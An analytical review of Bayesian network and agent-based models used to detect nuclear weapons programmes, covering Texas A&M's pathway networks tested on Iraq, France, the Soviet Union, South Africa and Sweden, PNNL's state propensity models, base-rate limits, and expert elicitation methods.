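Elmore divides the network into seven sections. One describes the organisation's resources, technical knowledge and infrastructure, and the arsenal it wants. The others cover enrichment, reprocessing, processing of the resulting material, the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, the nuclear core, and the finished arsenal. Most boxes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the state has a uranium mine or a reactor. In the enrichment section, a state needs some technologies in combination, while others are alternatives.

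A single box represents the enrichment method. Before any evidence is entered, its probabilities are 87% for "none", 6.3% for centrifuges, 3.2% for aerodynamic enrichment, 2.1% for gaseous diffusion, 1.0% for electromagnetic separation and 0.2% for lasers. These figures can't suit every period. Electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion were the preferred methods in the 1940s, and centrifuges came later, according to *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025), a study of why ten states chose uranium or plutonium.

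Texas A&M's earliest networks, from before Freeman's thesis, also had a problem with the direction of their arrows, which ran from the evidence to the routes. Elmore gives an example with four pieces of evidence that start with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 25%, and a route that starts at 35%. Confirming three of the four raises the route's probability to 85%, but the remaining piece of evidence stays at 40%. This is unrealistic, because an analyst who has found three signs of a centrifuge plant should expect to find a fourth.

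Reversing the arrows solves this problem but can create the opposite one. If the tables contain only certainties, one sign proves the route, which then implies all the other signs. Every indicator becomes "strong" in the strict sense used in some accounts of the Physical Model. Elmore's remedy was to add balancing boxes and "soften" the tables so that they left some doubt.

### Iraq, 1967 to 1991

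The Iraq run is the fullest of the four that Elmore used to check the network. The table shows the main evidence in order, with the network's response.

| Date | Evidence entered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Research reactor from the Soviet Union | All routes stay low |
| 1974 | Domestic uranium mine | Centrifuges 22% |
| 1976 | Laboratory able to separate plutonium, built with Italian help | Plutonium weapon 6.3%, all enrichment methods tiny |
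| 1981 | Israel bombs the French-supplied Osirak reactor | Plutonium weapon negligible |
| 1984 | Research towards electromagnetic enrichment | Electromagnetic 31% |
| 1985 | Research on gaseous diffusion | Diffusion 16%, electromagnetic under 8% |
| About 1987 | Equipment for electromagnetic enrichment | Electromagnetic 52% |
| August 1987 | Weapons-testing equipment from Germany | Uranium weapon over 40% |
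| 1988 | First home-made centrifuge component | Centrifuges almost 80% |
| 1989 | Iraq gives up on diffusion | Centrifuges 84% |
| 1990 | Imported centrifuge materials, then tests with uranium | Centrifuges 99.8% |
| 1990 | Weapon design information from abroad | Uranium weapon 67% |
| 1990 | Electromagnetic equipment starts working | Electromagnetic 33% |
| January 1991 | Further weapon design work | Uranium weapon 68% |

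The network's final result is correct, since Iraq was trying to build a uranium weapon when the Gulf War stopped it. But several of the intermediate steps look wrong.

In the network for 1976, the plutonium laboratory almost ruled out enrichment, but Iraq pursued enrichment by at least three methods in the 1980s. For 1981, Elmore changed the box for owning a reactor from "yes" to "no" because Israel had destroyed Osirak. The box had first been set to "yes" because of the Soviet reactor, so the change removed both reactors from the network.

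A more general problem is that the enrichment methods share one box, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%. When Iraq began work on diffusion in 1985, the probability of electromagnetic enrichment fell from 31% to under 8%, although Iraq hadn't abandoned it. When the electromagnetic equipment started working in 1990, the probability of that method rose to 33%, so the probability of centrifuges had to fall from 99.8% to 67% or less, although nothing had happened to the centrifuges. Elmore describes this as the network oscillating between two competing technologies, but Iraq was pursuing both, and modellers should have expected this kind of parallel effort from Freeman's list of weaknesses. If the evidence for the two methods had been equally strong, the box couldn't have given either more than 50%, even with both plants running. Giving each method its own yes-or-no box would fix this.

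It also isn't clear what the 99.8% measures. Elmore's charts label these figures "technical success", and the text describes this one as Iraq's likelihood of obtaining a centrifuge capability. If that is what it means, it is far too high, because Iraq had only just begun testing centrifuges with uranium. Elsewhere, Elmore uses the same kind of figure to show which method a state prefers. In that case, the network put almost all its probability on centrifuges shortly before the electromagnetic equipment came into use.

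The most serious problem is that Elmore dates the evidence by when something happened in Iraq, rather than by when outsiders learned of it. An analyst in 1988 could not have entered the first home-made centrifuge component without a source inside the programme. The reactors and the Italian laboratory involved foreign suppliers, so outsiders were more likely to know about them. With those entries and the uranium mine, the network never gave any enrichment method a probability above 22%, or a plutonium weapon one above about 6%. The run therefore shows how the network responds to a nearly complete file on Iraq, but it is little evidence of whether the network would have given a warning in the 1980s.

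### France, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Sweden

The French run began with the discovery of domestic uranium in 1948, which raised the probability of centrifuges to 26%, the highest for any method. In 1956 France started up a reactor built to produce plutonium. Elmore entered this as a domestic reactor, but the network still gave a plutonium weapon a probability of only 8.5%, below two uranium designs at 8.7% and 10.2%. The ranking changed only in July 1958, when France opened its reprocessing plant. Plutonium then rose to 21.6% and the uranium routes fell to almost zero. Once Elmore entered preparations for a test, plutonium reached 100%. France tested a plutonium weapon in February 1960, so the network ranked the correct route first for the 19 months before the test.

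The network was slower to move towards the correct design for the Soviet Union, which used plutonium in its first test in 1949. Elmore's first entry is the Soviet decision in 1940 to acquire uranium, which raised the probability of both uranium designs above 10% but left plutonium at practically zero. In 1944 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on information that was mainly useful for a plutonium weapon, but in the network the probability of a uranium design rose sharply. The probability of a plutonium design began to rise only in 1947, when construction started on a reactor and a reprocessing plant. According to Grape and colleagues, the first Soviet laboratory for weapons work had concentrated on reactors for plutonium since its creation in 1943.

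The fault is partly in how the network treats uranium. Both kinds of weapon need it, so finding a mine should make both routes easier, but in the Soviet run it raised the probability of only the uranium designs. In the French, Iraqi and South African runs, the probability of centrifuges also rose soon after the state gained a domestic supply. Grape and colleagues found that uranium resources affected the choice of route in only one of their ten cases.

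South Africa had a working uranium plant by 1952, and with this evidence the network gave centrifuges a probability of 36% and aerodynamic enrichment 17%. Research in the early 1970s raised the probability for centrifuges to 78.5%. Elmore then entered the 1974 transfer of aerodynamic technology from a West German firm, which raised the probability of aerodynamic enrichment to 77%. It rose to 94% when the enrichment plant began operating in 1975. The final result was correct, but the network had given the wrong method a fairly high probability just before the transfer. Grape and colleagues note that South Africa acquired centrifuge information but did not use it in the weapons programme.

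The weapon estimates for South Africa moved surprisingly little until the end. With the enrichment plant running, the probability of each of the two uranium designs rose from a little over 10% to about 15%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. In 1977 South Africa tested a weapon assembly without its nuclear core. When Elmore entered this test as evidence, the probability of the correct design rose from 15% to 99.4%, a ratio of more than 900. France shows the same pattern: the reprocessing plant and its plutonium had a ratio of about 3, while the ratio for the test preparations was effectively infinite. The network therefore gave high probabilities only when it received evidence that was close to an announcement.

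Sweden explored building a plutonium weapon but gave up the idea. Elmore's first entry is a small quantity of plutonium that Sweden acquired from Britain in 1957, which put the probability of a plutonium weapon at 7.8%. Progress on the non-nuclear side of weapon design raised this to 29.8% by the end of the decade. The network correctly did not point to enrichment, which Grape and colleagues say Sweden never seriously considered because it seemed too demanding and expensive.

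Sweden's score looks oddly high compared with France's, however. Sweden scored 29.8% with a small purchased quantity of plutonium and no reprocessing plant. France had a working reactor and reprocessing plant in 1958, less than two years before its test, but scored 21.6%. A yes-or-no entry for plutonium can't distinguish a laboratory sample from continuous production. An agency that flagged countries scoring above 25% would have investigated Sweden but missed France until its test preparations.

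The Swedish run also depends on choices about what to enter. Grape and colleagues describe several reactors that Sweden built, but Elmore left the reactor box unset when entering the plutonium, then set it to "no" for 1970, when the government cancelled a planned reactor. The plutonium route still stayed open in the network because Sweden kept its plutonium. The network's input was a list of equipment, which could not directly show that the Swedish government had changed its mind.

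### Simulated states and suppliers

BANE is meant to handle this kind of change, because its states make decisions and affect one another. It is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules. "Agent" here means a simulated state, company or person. Proliferating agents try to get a weapon or at least the ability to build one. Defensive agents try to find and stop them. Most neutral agents are irrelevant, but a few can supply useful goods or knowledge.

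Each step represents about a month. A proliferating agent ranks the options in its own copy of the network, then checks whether it can afford the preferred one and accept the risk of detection. Next, it asks friendly agents for help, which it accepts if they offer a better chance of success than its own research. After all the proliferating agents have moved, the defensive agents search for them, look for a bottleneck in any programme they find, and try to block it or turn suppliers against the programme. Elmore and Charlton (2013), in *Bayesian Network Enviroment for Agent Based Modeling Proliferation Risk Analysis*, had already identified technical limits, relative cost, time and the difficulty of detection as the factors a proliferating agent weighs.

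The ranking uses two measures from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, and mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty would disappear, on average, if another quantity became known:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

I(R; X) = H(R) − H(R | X)

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of making a route work, which is 1 bit of entropy. It lacks two components and has a 50% chance of getting each. Its chance of making the route work would rise to 90% if it got the first component and fall to 10% if it failed. For the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. The mutual information is 0.53 bits for the first component and 0.03 bits for the second, so the state should work on the first. A defensive agent should watch the same component, because learning whether the state has it would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the route the most.

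Outside help speeds up the simulated programmes considerably. In one pair of runs, a state working alone took 86 steps to come within reach of a weapon, and a state that received two centrifuge technologies from abroad took 46. In another pair, a state with access to an illicit supply network took 91 steps even though defensive agents set it back twice, while an isolated state took 112. The numbers depend on Elmore's chosen rates of progress and interference. But the emphasis on suppliers looks right, since Grape and colleagues conclude that relations with other governments and with proliferation networks mattered far more to the choice of route than uranium resources did.

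The historical runs don't test this part of BANE. Elmore entered each transfer and discovery at its historical date, so the simulation never determined whether Iraq would build centrifuges. To represent Israel's bombing of Osirak, Elmore switched off the reactor in the model. A proper test would start the simulation with Iraq's resources and contacts of 1967, let the decision rules select its actions, and count how often it turned to enrichment after losing the reactor. If it usually did, and at roughly the historical date, that would be evidence for the rules.

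### Testing the claim

Elmore concludes, much as Mella did, that there are too few historical cases ever to validate the network, but that the runs for France, South Africa, Iraq and Sweden verify it "to a sufficient degree". That is fair if it means that the program runs and its output usually moves in the direction its designers expected. But Elmore also makes the stronger claim that the network ultimately gives the same outcome as the historical cases.

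A much simpler rule does nearly as well on these programmes. It predicts that a state will use whichever weapons material it most recently gained a working plant to make. This gives plutonium for France in 1958, enriched uranium for South Africa in 1975, and plutonium for the Soviet Union in 1948. All three predictions are right and come at about the same time as the network's. The network does better on Sweden, which never had such a plant. To justify its extra complexity for the other states, it would have to predict the right route before the plant opened, and it generally didn't.

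The probabilities come largely from judgement. Elmore says that technical experts can estimate how much each component contributes to a step, and Freeman's priors depend on what the user enters about motives and resources. *Assessment Tool for Nuclear Material Acquisition Pathways* (Ford, 2008) describes a related model from the same university. That model took the resources needed for each step from historical cases and published expert opinion, so past programmes directly informed its numbers. Their influence on Freeman's and Mella's networks is harder to trace, but experts on proliferation probably thought of Pakistan or Iraq when they estimated the difficulty of centrifuges.

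Elmore argues that running several cases prevents modellers from tuning the network to a few of them. This is true only if they fix the tables before they see the results. Even then, four or six cases can't constrain a network with well over a hundred boxes, because many different sets of tables would produce the same final answers, particularly when the last piece of evidence is a weapons test.

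The biggest gap is that the test cases include no state without a programme. All six of Elmore's states had one, and Mella describes the nine as cases of state proliferation. The runs can therefore show how often the network misses a programme or picks the wrong route, but not how often it would report a programme where none exists.

A civil nuclear industry could easily cause a false alarm. Grape and colleagues mention that a few states with only civilian nuclear energy have operated reprocessing plants. If one of them also had a uranium mine and a reactor, its entries in the network would look much like those for France in 1958. With the same priors, the network would give it roughly the same 21.6% chance of a plutonium weapon. That figure would be about right if one in five states with such an industry were building a weapon, but far too high if only one in fifty were. Modellers could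 check this by running the network on every state with the same facilities, including those that never wanted a weapon. The physical evidence would hardly differ between these states, so the result would depend mostly on the priors, and therefore on how well anyone can judge what a government wants.

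## Models of which states will seek nuclear weapons

Factories and reactors are poor evidence of what a government wants, so some modellers also look at its politics. The top box in PNNL's network is a state's propensity to proliferate, meaning how likely it is to seek a weapon. Coles and colleagues based the rest on decades of debate among political scientists about why a few states want nuclear weapons and most don't.

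Early forecasters thought that capability would determine which states sought nuclear weapons. President Kennedy predicted many new nuclear powers as the technology spread, but far fewer appeared than he predicted. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer argued that a capable state also needs a motive before it decides to build nuclear weapons. He listed fifteen relevant conditions, such as a nuclear threat, pariah status or a lost war, and used them to calculate a yearly "nuclear propensity" between 0 and 1. His figure for Pakistan rose sharply from about 1970, and Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972.

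### From theories to boxes

Coles and colleagues sorted the published theories into four groups: technical capability, security, domestic politics, and national identity and psychology. A theory could contribute evidence to the network only if there were data on it for each state and year. Most of these data came from two datasets, one by Singh and Way (154 countries, 1945 to 2000) and one by Jo and Gartzke (mostly 1939 to 1992).

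| Theory | Box | What the box records |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened states want weapons | Disputes | Militarised disputes with other states, averaged over five years |
| A nuclear-armed protector makes them unnecessary | Allies | Whether the state has a defence pact with one of five major powers |
| States that depend on trade have more to lose | Economic interdependence | Exports plus imports as a share of GDP |
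| Democracies are less motivated | Level of democracy | A score for political competition and limits on the executive |
| Treaties reduce a state's interest | Motivation not to proliferate | Points for each agreement in force |
| A state needs the means | Nuclear technologies | How many of seven relevant resources and industries it has |

The models largely leave out leadership and identity, though several of the theories give them a central role. The network's motivation box is supposed to cover national pride, but none of the 25 boxes is for who governs a state or how its people see its place in the world. Singh and Way had a measure of frustrated status but left it out of their main results because missing data would have forced them to drop more than 1,000 observations.

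Some of the measures are also doubtful proxies for the factors in the theory. A state gets three points towards "motivation not to proliferate" if it has accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, two for ratifying the nuclear test ban and three for belonging to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. This scoring makes sense if states sign because they have lost interest in weapons, but Iraq ran its hidden programme under safeguards, and for a state like that, each agreement moves the score in the wrong direction. Coles and colleagues cite a 2009 critique by Montgomery and Sagan, who criticised poor proxies for the influence of treaties and warned against applying such results to policy too quickly.

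### Filling in the tables

Three boxes point to propensity: motivation, nuclear capability, and the barriers that treaties and inspections put in a state's way. With so few past cases to learn from, the team started with a simple formula for the first two:

risk = 3 × motivation + 2 × capability

Each factor is low (0), moderate (1) or high (2). A highly motivated state with little capability scores 6 out of 10, and a highly capable state with little motivation scores 4. The team used these scores to guide the probabilities it entered in the table, and later adjusted the table to include the barriers.

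Adding the factors means that either one alone creates some risk. Jon Phillips, whose index Coles and colleagues also describe, multiplies them:

potential = capability × (1 − strength of treaties and inspections) × motivation

Here a state with no motivation scores zero, however advanced its industry is. Multiplying motivation by capability seems right for the chance that a state will have a weapon soon, because it needs both. Adding them makes more sense over a longer period, since a motivated state can acquire the means, and Coles and colleagues suggest that having the capability might itself lead a government to want a weapon. The network has a single propensity box for both the short-term and the longer-term chance.

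The thirteen indicators of motivation also needed tables. Three laboratory experts used a set of cards to rank the indicators by importance, and the team combined their rankings. The team then adjusted the probabilities by trial and error until the indicators fell in roughly the same order when ranked by their mutual information with motivation, the measure that Elmore's simulated states used to choose between options. Treaty commitments (0.33) and rivals' nuclear programmes (0.31) were the most informative, and the share of democracies in the region (0.03) was the least.

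A ranking is a weak basis for a probability table, because many different tables would put the indicators in the same order but could give very different answers for a particular state. The experts also disagreed about the order. One ranked conventional military threat first of the thirteen indicators, while the others ranked it eighth and tenth. Statistics could have helped estimate the size of some effects. In one of Singh and Way's models, an enduring rivalry was associated with a 743% increase in the rate at which states acquired nuclear weapons, and a great-power alliance with a 64% decrease, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level.

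### Sixteen states, 1945 to 2000

The team ran the network for every country and year in the data and published the results for sixteen states. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the team calls 2 or less very low and 4 or more very high.

| Group | States | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, little apparent motive | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany | About 2 |
| Less capable, some motive | North Korea, Pakistan | 2.0 to 3.5 |
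| | Afghanistan | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| | Libya | Low |
| Capable, some motive | India, Israel | 3.0 to 4.0 for most of the period |
| | Iran, South Africa | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Less capable, little apparent motive | Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, Thailand | 1.2 to 2.6 |

Coles and colleagues count one failure in sixteen, Libya, which the network scored low throughout although it pursued a weapon for part of the period. That count is generous because the team had grouped the states by capability and apparent motive, which are also the network's main inputs. A high score for a capable state with a motive therefore mostly confirms that the arithmetic is correct. The scores also cover the same range for South Africa, which built nuclear weapons, and Iran, which did not. The team accepts this as "not inconsistent" with states that might or might not have started a programme, but almost any middling score would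 meet that standard.

The scores also jump in 1992 for all sixteen states. Most of Jo and Gartzke's data end that year, and the missing data caused the jump rather than any change in the world.

For Libya, the team proposes looking for the missing motive and adjusting the network to reflect it. A node for leadership might well help. But if the modellers add it because they know the network missed Libya, they can no longer use Libya to test the network.

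The main statistical test was whether adding social factors to technical ones brought the network closer to Singh and Way's classification of each state in each year. The team translated each classification into probabilities for the five levels of propensity, so that "not interested" became 99% "very low" and "acquiring" became 99% "very high". They then measured the distance between these probabilities and the network's output. The full network was closer than a purely technical version 59% of the time, where 50% would mean that the social factors added nothing. Its average distance was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for technical factors alone and 0.86 for social factors alone.

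So the social factors help a little. The team reports high statistical significance (p < 0.001), but a country's status rarely changes from year to year, so the thousands of country-years amount to far fewer independent observations. The team also confirmed that a different translation into probabilities changes the result.

A distance of 0.73 is poor, because a rule that rates every state "very low" in every year would do much better. The rule's distance is about 0.01 when a state isn't interested in weapons and at most 1.41 when it is, so its average would be below 0.3 even if a fifth of all country-years involved some interest. The rule would be useless for warning, but it outscores the network because the network spreads its probability over several levels for states that almost certainly have no interest in nuclear weapons. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "not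 perfectly calibrated".

An earlier version had the same problem. The team tested it on six African states, using evidence from web searches that a researcher rated for reliability and bias. The network gave South Africa a 42% chance of "very high" propensity, Nigeria 35%, Ghana 18%, Senegal 16% and Gabon 12%, and ranked Uganda last. PNNL's experts thought the order was about right. But the reported changes imply that the network started at roughly 20% before the team entered any evidence, as if all five levels were equally likely. The team also points out that web searches turn up far more about Nigeria than about Gabon, which could have affected the results.

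### Two related networks

Holcombe's MIT thesis, *Development of a Bayesian Network to monitor the probability of nuclear proliferation* (2008), put more emphasis on events. Its network covers the causes, factors and capabilities that lead to proliferation, with probabilities taken from theory and expert opinion. The user enters historical and current events, and the network estimates how dangerous a particular country is and which factors are responsible. Holcombe and Golay issued the work as a technical report in 2010.

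Updating on events should make a network quicker to respond. If a state's rival tests a weapon or its protector withdraws, an analyst can enter the event the same day, whereas a five-year average of disputes takes years to adjust. But someone has to decide which events count, and people notice more events in countries they already suspect.

Holcombe also argues that Bayesian methods allow accurate predictions from less data than classical statistics needs. With little data, though, the predictions depend mostly on the experts' probabilities and may not be accurate.

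*Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement* (White, Coles and Subbaiah, 2016) describes a joint model by PNNL and Texas A&M that gives statistics a larger role. The model builds on research by Fuhrmann and Tkach of Texas A&M and on statistical studies of how proliferation relates to states' proximity and political relationships. Expert judgement supplements the historical data, which White and colleagues consider important because the reasons states seek weapons change over time. For example, treaties have spread since the 1950s, so data from that decade cannot show how a state behaves once nearly all its neighbours have renounced nuclear weapons.

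This combination should produce better-grounded tables than card rankings. But the states that supply the correlations cannot also be used to test the model, and each expert correction departs from the data in a way that is hard to check.

Crevar (2024) makes a smaller claim for a more recent model, presented in *A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Crevar says it will help analysts see whether a country is trending towards a weapons programme, but will not predict whether the country builds a bomb. Crevar found a higher risk of starting a programme among states with access to fissile material (the kind that can fuel a weapon), delivery systems and the relevant technology.

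### What a propensity score is worth

Very few states seek nuclear weapons, and this limits any forecast of which ones will. Suppose that 2% of cases are proliferators, and that a model flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 cases, the model would flag 18 of the 20 proliferators and 98 of the 980 others. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

The model in this example is probably much better than any that exists. For half its flags to be correct, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 10% to under 2% while it still caught 90% of proliferators. Predicting which states will start a programme next year is harder, because new programmes are rarer than existing ones. If one state in 200 starts a programme in a given year, about 4% of the same model's flags would be correct.

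A flag can still be useful as a prior for a pathway model. In the first section, the invented state's imports and workshop multiplied the odds of a weapons programme by 24 if the two were independent, and by 9 if a growing aerospace industry could explain both. The table applies those factors to different priors.

| | Prior | Signs independent | Signs share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the propensity model | 15% | 82% | 62% |
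| No propensity model | 2% | 33% | 16% |
| Not flagged | 0.2% | 5% | 2% |

The bottom row may be the most practical result, because it tells an agency with few analysts which oddities can wait.

A propensity score can't show that work has begun, because a state's rivals, alliances and type of government are usually the same the year before it starts a programme as the year after. India scored between 3 and 4 for most of the period, which marks it as a state to watch, but analysts need evidence of activity to date any decision. *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information* (White, Whitney and Gastelum, 2013) describes how PNNL moved from one comprehensive model to a set of linked smaller ones. The laboratory's later networks use evidence about particular facilities.

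Joining the two kinds of model also risks counting industry and fissile material twice, because PNNL's full network already includes them. Taking the prior from the social factors alone would avoid this, but that version of the network had the worst average distance in PNNL's test.

### Should an inspectorate score states?

PNNL hoped that inspectors would use its work. Its 2010 paper, *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, proposed feeding safeguards information into the network to indicate high-risk countries, and suggested using it to set priorities and as part of evaluating individual states. This conflicts with the IAEA's description of its own methods.

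*Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, by Cooley and Moran, lists the six factors the agency considers for each state: the state's safeguards agreement and the agency's conclusions under it, its nuclear capabilities, the quality of its system for accounting for nuclear material, which inspection measures are feasible there, how well it cooperates, and the agency's experience in the country. The agency uses these factors to plan effective inspections but may not use them to grade states. Safeguards must not discriminate, so decisions have to rest on facts whose interpretation doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

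Cooley and Moran, who work at the US Y-12 nuclear complex, also considered numerical scores and decided that the general characteristics behind these factors "cannot be meaningfully quantified". They allow performance indicators for some narrower elements. An agency could count how often a state acknowledges a request within a month, but a single number for "cooperation" would lump together states that can't meet their obligations and states that won't.

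PNNL's network applies the same tables to every state, but it is still open to the charge of discrimination because the tables give lower scores to democracies and to states that have a defence pact with the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China. A non-aligned monarchy could keep perfect nuclear accounts, admit every inspector and still attract more inspections than a US ally with the same reactors. It would have a legitimate complaint, and the IAEA depends on the cooperation of such states. National governments don't share the IAEA's duty to treat states even-handedly, so a propensity model fits better in an export-control office, which Coles and colleagues also list among the possible users.

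The modellers have a better answer on measurement. They argued in a 2010 paper that a network uses political scientists' theories in a "quantitative and transparent" way. An analyst who privately regards a state as dangerous has already given it a high prior, which nobody can inspect or correct. Unaided judgement also has a mixed record, since intelligence analysts have misjudged the timing of foreign programmes by years. With a network, a critic can change the probability table for alliances and see whether the estimate changes. The disagreement over conventional threat came to light only because PNNL made its experts rank the indicators.

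PNNL then merged the three rankings into one, which hid the disagreement again. Running the network separately with each expert's tables and publishing the range would be more transparent. If a state scored 2 with one expert's tables and 4 with another's, the reader would know that the score depends more on the choice of expert than on the state.

Refusing to score states also has a drawback. An agency that gives every state the same 2% prior will raise its estimate to 33% wherever it finds the two independent signs. If the propensity model were as good as the invented one, the correct estimate would be 82% in some of those states and 5% in others, so the agency would investigate the first group too little and the second too much. But nobody has shown that a real model comes close to catching 90% of proliferators while wrongly flagging only 10% of other states. With a worse model, the agency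 would give up treating states equally for very little benefit.

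## Models that help non-experts read mixed evidence

An agency can use a propensity score to choose which countries to watch, but someone still has to judge from a photograph what goes on inside a particular building. Few analysts know enough about the fuel cycle, construction and satellite imagery to do this alone. Around 2013 and 2014, PNNL's Multi-Source Signatures for Nuclear Programs project tried to put specialists' knowledge into Bayesian networks that other analysts could use. According to *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment*, the networks draw on text, imagery, sensor output and audio or video recordings. Some cover engineering topics, and others cover a whole country or a single facility.

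The project was part of PNNL's Signature Discovery Initiative, which aimed to develop one detection method for many fields, from cancer prognosis to computer security. *Research towards a systematic signature discovery process* (Baker, Barr and colleagues, 2013) defines a signature as a distinguishing measurement, pattern or collection of data that identifies whatever the analyst is looking for. In Bayesian terms, a signature is an indicator or set of indicators with a high likelihood ratio.

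### Several small networks instead of one

*Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information* (White, Whitney and Gastelum, 2013) explains why PNNL replaced its one comprehensive network with a set of linked networks. Each network covers one sub-problem and can use the experts and data that suit it, so a reactor engineer doesn't have to give an opinion on trade policy. Analysts can run a network alone or with others, and can also use it to identify what data they lack.

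The drawback is that an analyst who combines the answers can easily count the same evidence twice. In the invented case from the first section, machine-tool imports raised the probability of a weapons programme from 5% to 24%. Suppose the analyst uses that 24% as the prior in a facility network that also has a box for imports, and enters the same import evidence again. With the same likelihood ratio, the probability rises to 65%, although nobody has learned anything new. A single large network would have only one box for the imports, so the evidence couldn't be entered twice.

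### Choosing the question

Baker and colleagues based their general procedure on a survey of more than 1,000 articles, about 100 of which they chose for closer study. In their procedure, modellers first specify the target and a list of possible answers. They also decide whether the model is about the past, the present or the future.

A network can therefore find only what its makers thought of. In the conference slides *Signature Discovery*, Baker (2014) notes that having to specify a target currently rules out anomaly detection, the search for anything unusual. If a state took a route to a weapon that no expert had mentioned, the network would have no box for it.

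PNNL's published example is a network that predicts how likely a country is to participate in the international nonproliferation regime, the system of treaties and inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's state propensity model instead used treaty membership as evidence about what a state wanted.

Much of the answer in this example is public, so modellers could look up whether a country has ratified a treaty and check the network's predictions against the record. But accurate predictions here would be little evidence that the facility networks are accurate, because governments want others to know that they have ratified a treaty, but not that they have built a secret plant.

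### Getting probabilities out of experts

The modellers then need a list of observable signs, which usually comes from a group of experts. Baker and colleagues warn that brainstorming often goes wrong because people forget or withhold ideas while others are talking, worry about how the group will judge them, or make less effort when nobody is individually responsible. Missing a sign matters more for a network than for an ordinary report, because a sign that nobody mentions has no box in the network and an analyst can't enter it later. Asking each expert for a written list before the meeting would probably help.

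Next, the modellers divide each quantity into a few categories. Coles and colleagues divided the share of democracies among a state's neighbours into under 25%, 25 to 30%, 30 to 35%, and over 35%. They began with categories of equal width and sometimes moved the boundaries to spread the cases more evenly. With these categories, the model treats 36% the same as 90% but differently from 34%.

The probability tables are the hardest part. Booker points out in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that experts may be the only source of information on rare or unprecedented events. Even when data exist, they may not fit the network. Coles and colleagues had data on unrest and on democracy, but none of their datasets had a variable for "domestic conditions", the box that combined the two.

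Experts can't fill in thousands of table entries one by one, so modellers use shortcuts. In the causal version of their network, Coles and colleagues used a "noisy-OR gate". In its simplest form, the expert estimates the probability that each cause would produce the effect on its own, and a formula combines the estimates:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a rival's weapons programme has a 50% chance of motivating a state, and the loss of an ally has a 30% chance. Together, they have a 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% chance of motivating it. With this formula, an expert supplies 13 numbers for thirteen yes-or-no causes instead of 8,192. The formula assumes that each cause works independently, so it can't represent a state that is motivated by losing an ally only if it also has a rival.

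Another approach avoids asking experts for probabilities. *Parameterizing Bayesian network Representations of Social-Behavioral Models by Expert Elicitation*, an early PNNL paper, proposes using conjoint analysis, a technique common in market research. Experts compare whole cases that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature influenced their choices. In later PNNL work, *The Utility in Conjoint Analysis as a Fast Expert Elicitation Technique*, Jefferson, Heller and colleagues (2021) had experts make a series of choices between two alternatives, then calculated weights for many experts at once. The results largely matched those from fitting each participant separately.

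Choosing between two cases is easier than estimating a probability, but the weights estimated from those choices are hard to interpret, because they measure how consistently the experts choose rather than how strong they think the evidence is. Suppose experts see pairs of buildings that differ only in their fencing, and pick the fenced building as the more suspicious 80% of the time. The odds of that choice are 4 to 1, but that doesn't make 4 the likelihood ratio for a fence. If all the experts thought a fence was very slightly suspicious, they would pick the fenced building every time, and the estimated weight would be enormous.

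It isn't clear which method of eliciting opinions for use in computational models is best. Dalton, Brothers and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Elicitation Method Selection Process and Method Comparison*, found little research that systematically compared the methods. They drew up criteria for choosing one and ran a small trial.

Experts may disagree whatever method is used. The three who ranked indicators for the propensity model disagreed quite strongly. The rank correlations between pairs of experts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, were about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.65. One expert ranked economic interdependence fifth of the thirteen indicators and another ranked it last. The way the rankings are combined also affects the result. Conventional military threat came eighth in PNNL's combined list, but a simple average would have put it sixth.

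### Calibrating the network

Calibration means adjusting the tables until the network gives sensible answers. One way to judge whether the answers are sensible is to compare them with outside data. Whitney and Walsh (2010), in *Calibrating Bayesian Network Representations of Social-Behavioral Models*, built a network from published research on political radicalisation and compared it with a separate database on the behaviour of minority organisations. A poor match could mean that either the network or the published findings were wrong.

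The other option is to adjust the tables until the network reproduces the experts' conclusions, but the modellers then need new cases for the test. Baker and colleagues recommend training and testing on separate cases, with all the training cases earlier than the test cases. For a network built by experts, it would also make sense to have the test cases judged by specialists who did not help fill in the tables.

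### Reading a building

*Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models* (White, Gastelum and Whitney, 2014) describes a network for judging whether open-source information about a facility is consistent with its declared use. The factors include the facility's location, security and safety features, which specialists said were crucial to their own assessments.

An invented case shows how a non-expert might use such a network. A state declares that a building is a store for farm machinery. Specialists have supplied these probabilities:

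| Sign | If the declaration is true | If it is false | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote location | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Guarded double fence | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Tall ventilation stack | 2% | 30% | 15 | 0.71 |

The analyst starts with a 2% probability that the declaration is false. The building is remote and has a guarded double fence, which raises the probability to 45% if the signs are conditionally independent. Cloud hides the roof in the only photograph, so the analyst can't tell whether it has a stack. The analyst should leave that box unset, which keeps the probability at 45%. A beginner who enters "no" because no stack is visible will lower it to 37%.

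The network also gives the analyst a reason to ask for a better photograph, because a visible stack would raise the probability to 92% and a clear view of a roof with no stack would lower it to 37%.

A probability of 92% would mean only that the building is probably not a store for farm machinery. It could be nuclear, but it could also be, for example, an army depot or a chemical works. To judge which is most likely, the analyst needs another network with these alternatives in its top box and a prior for each.

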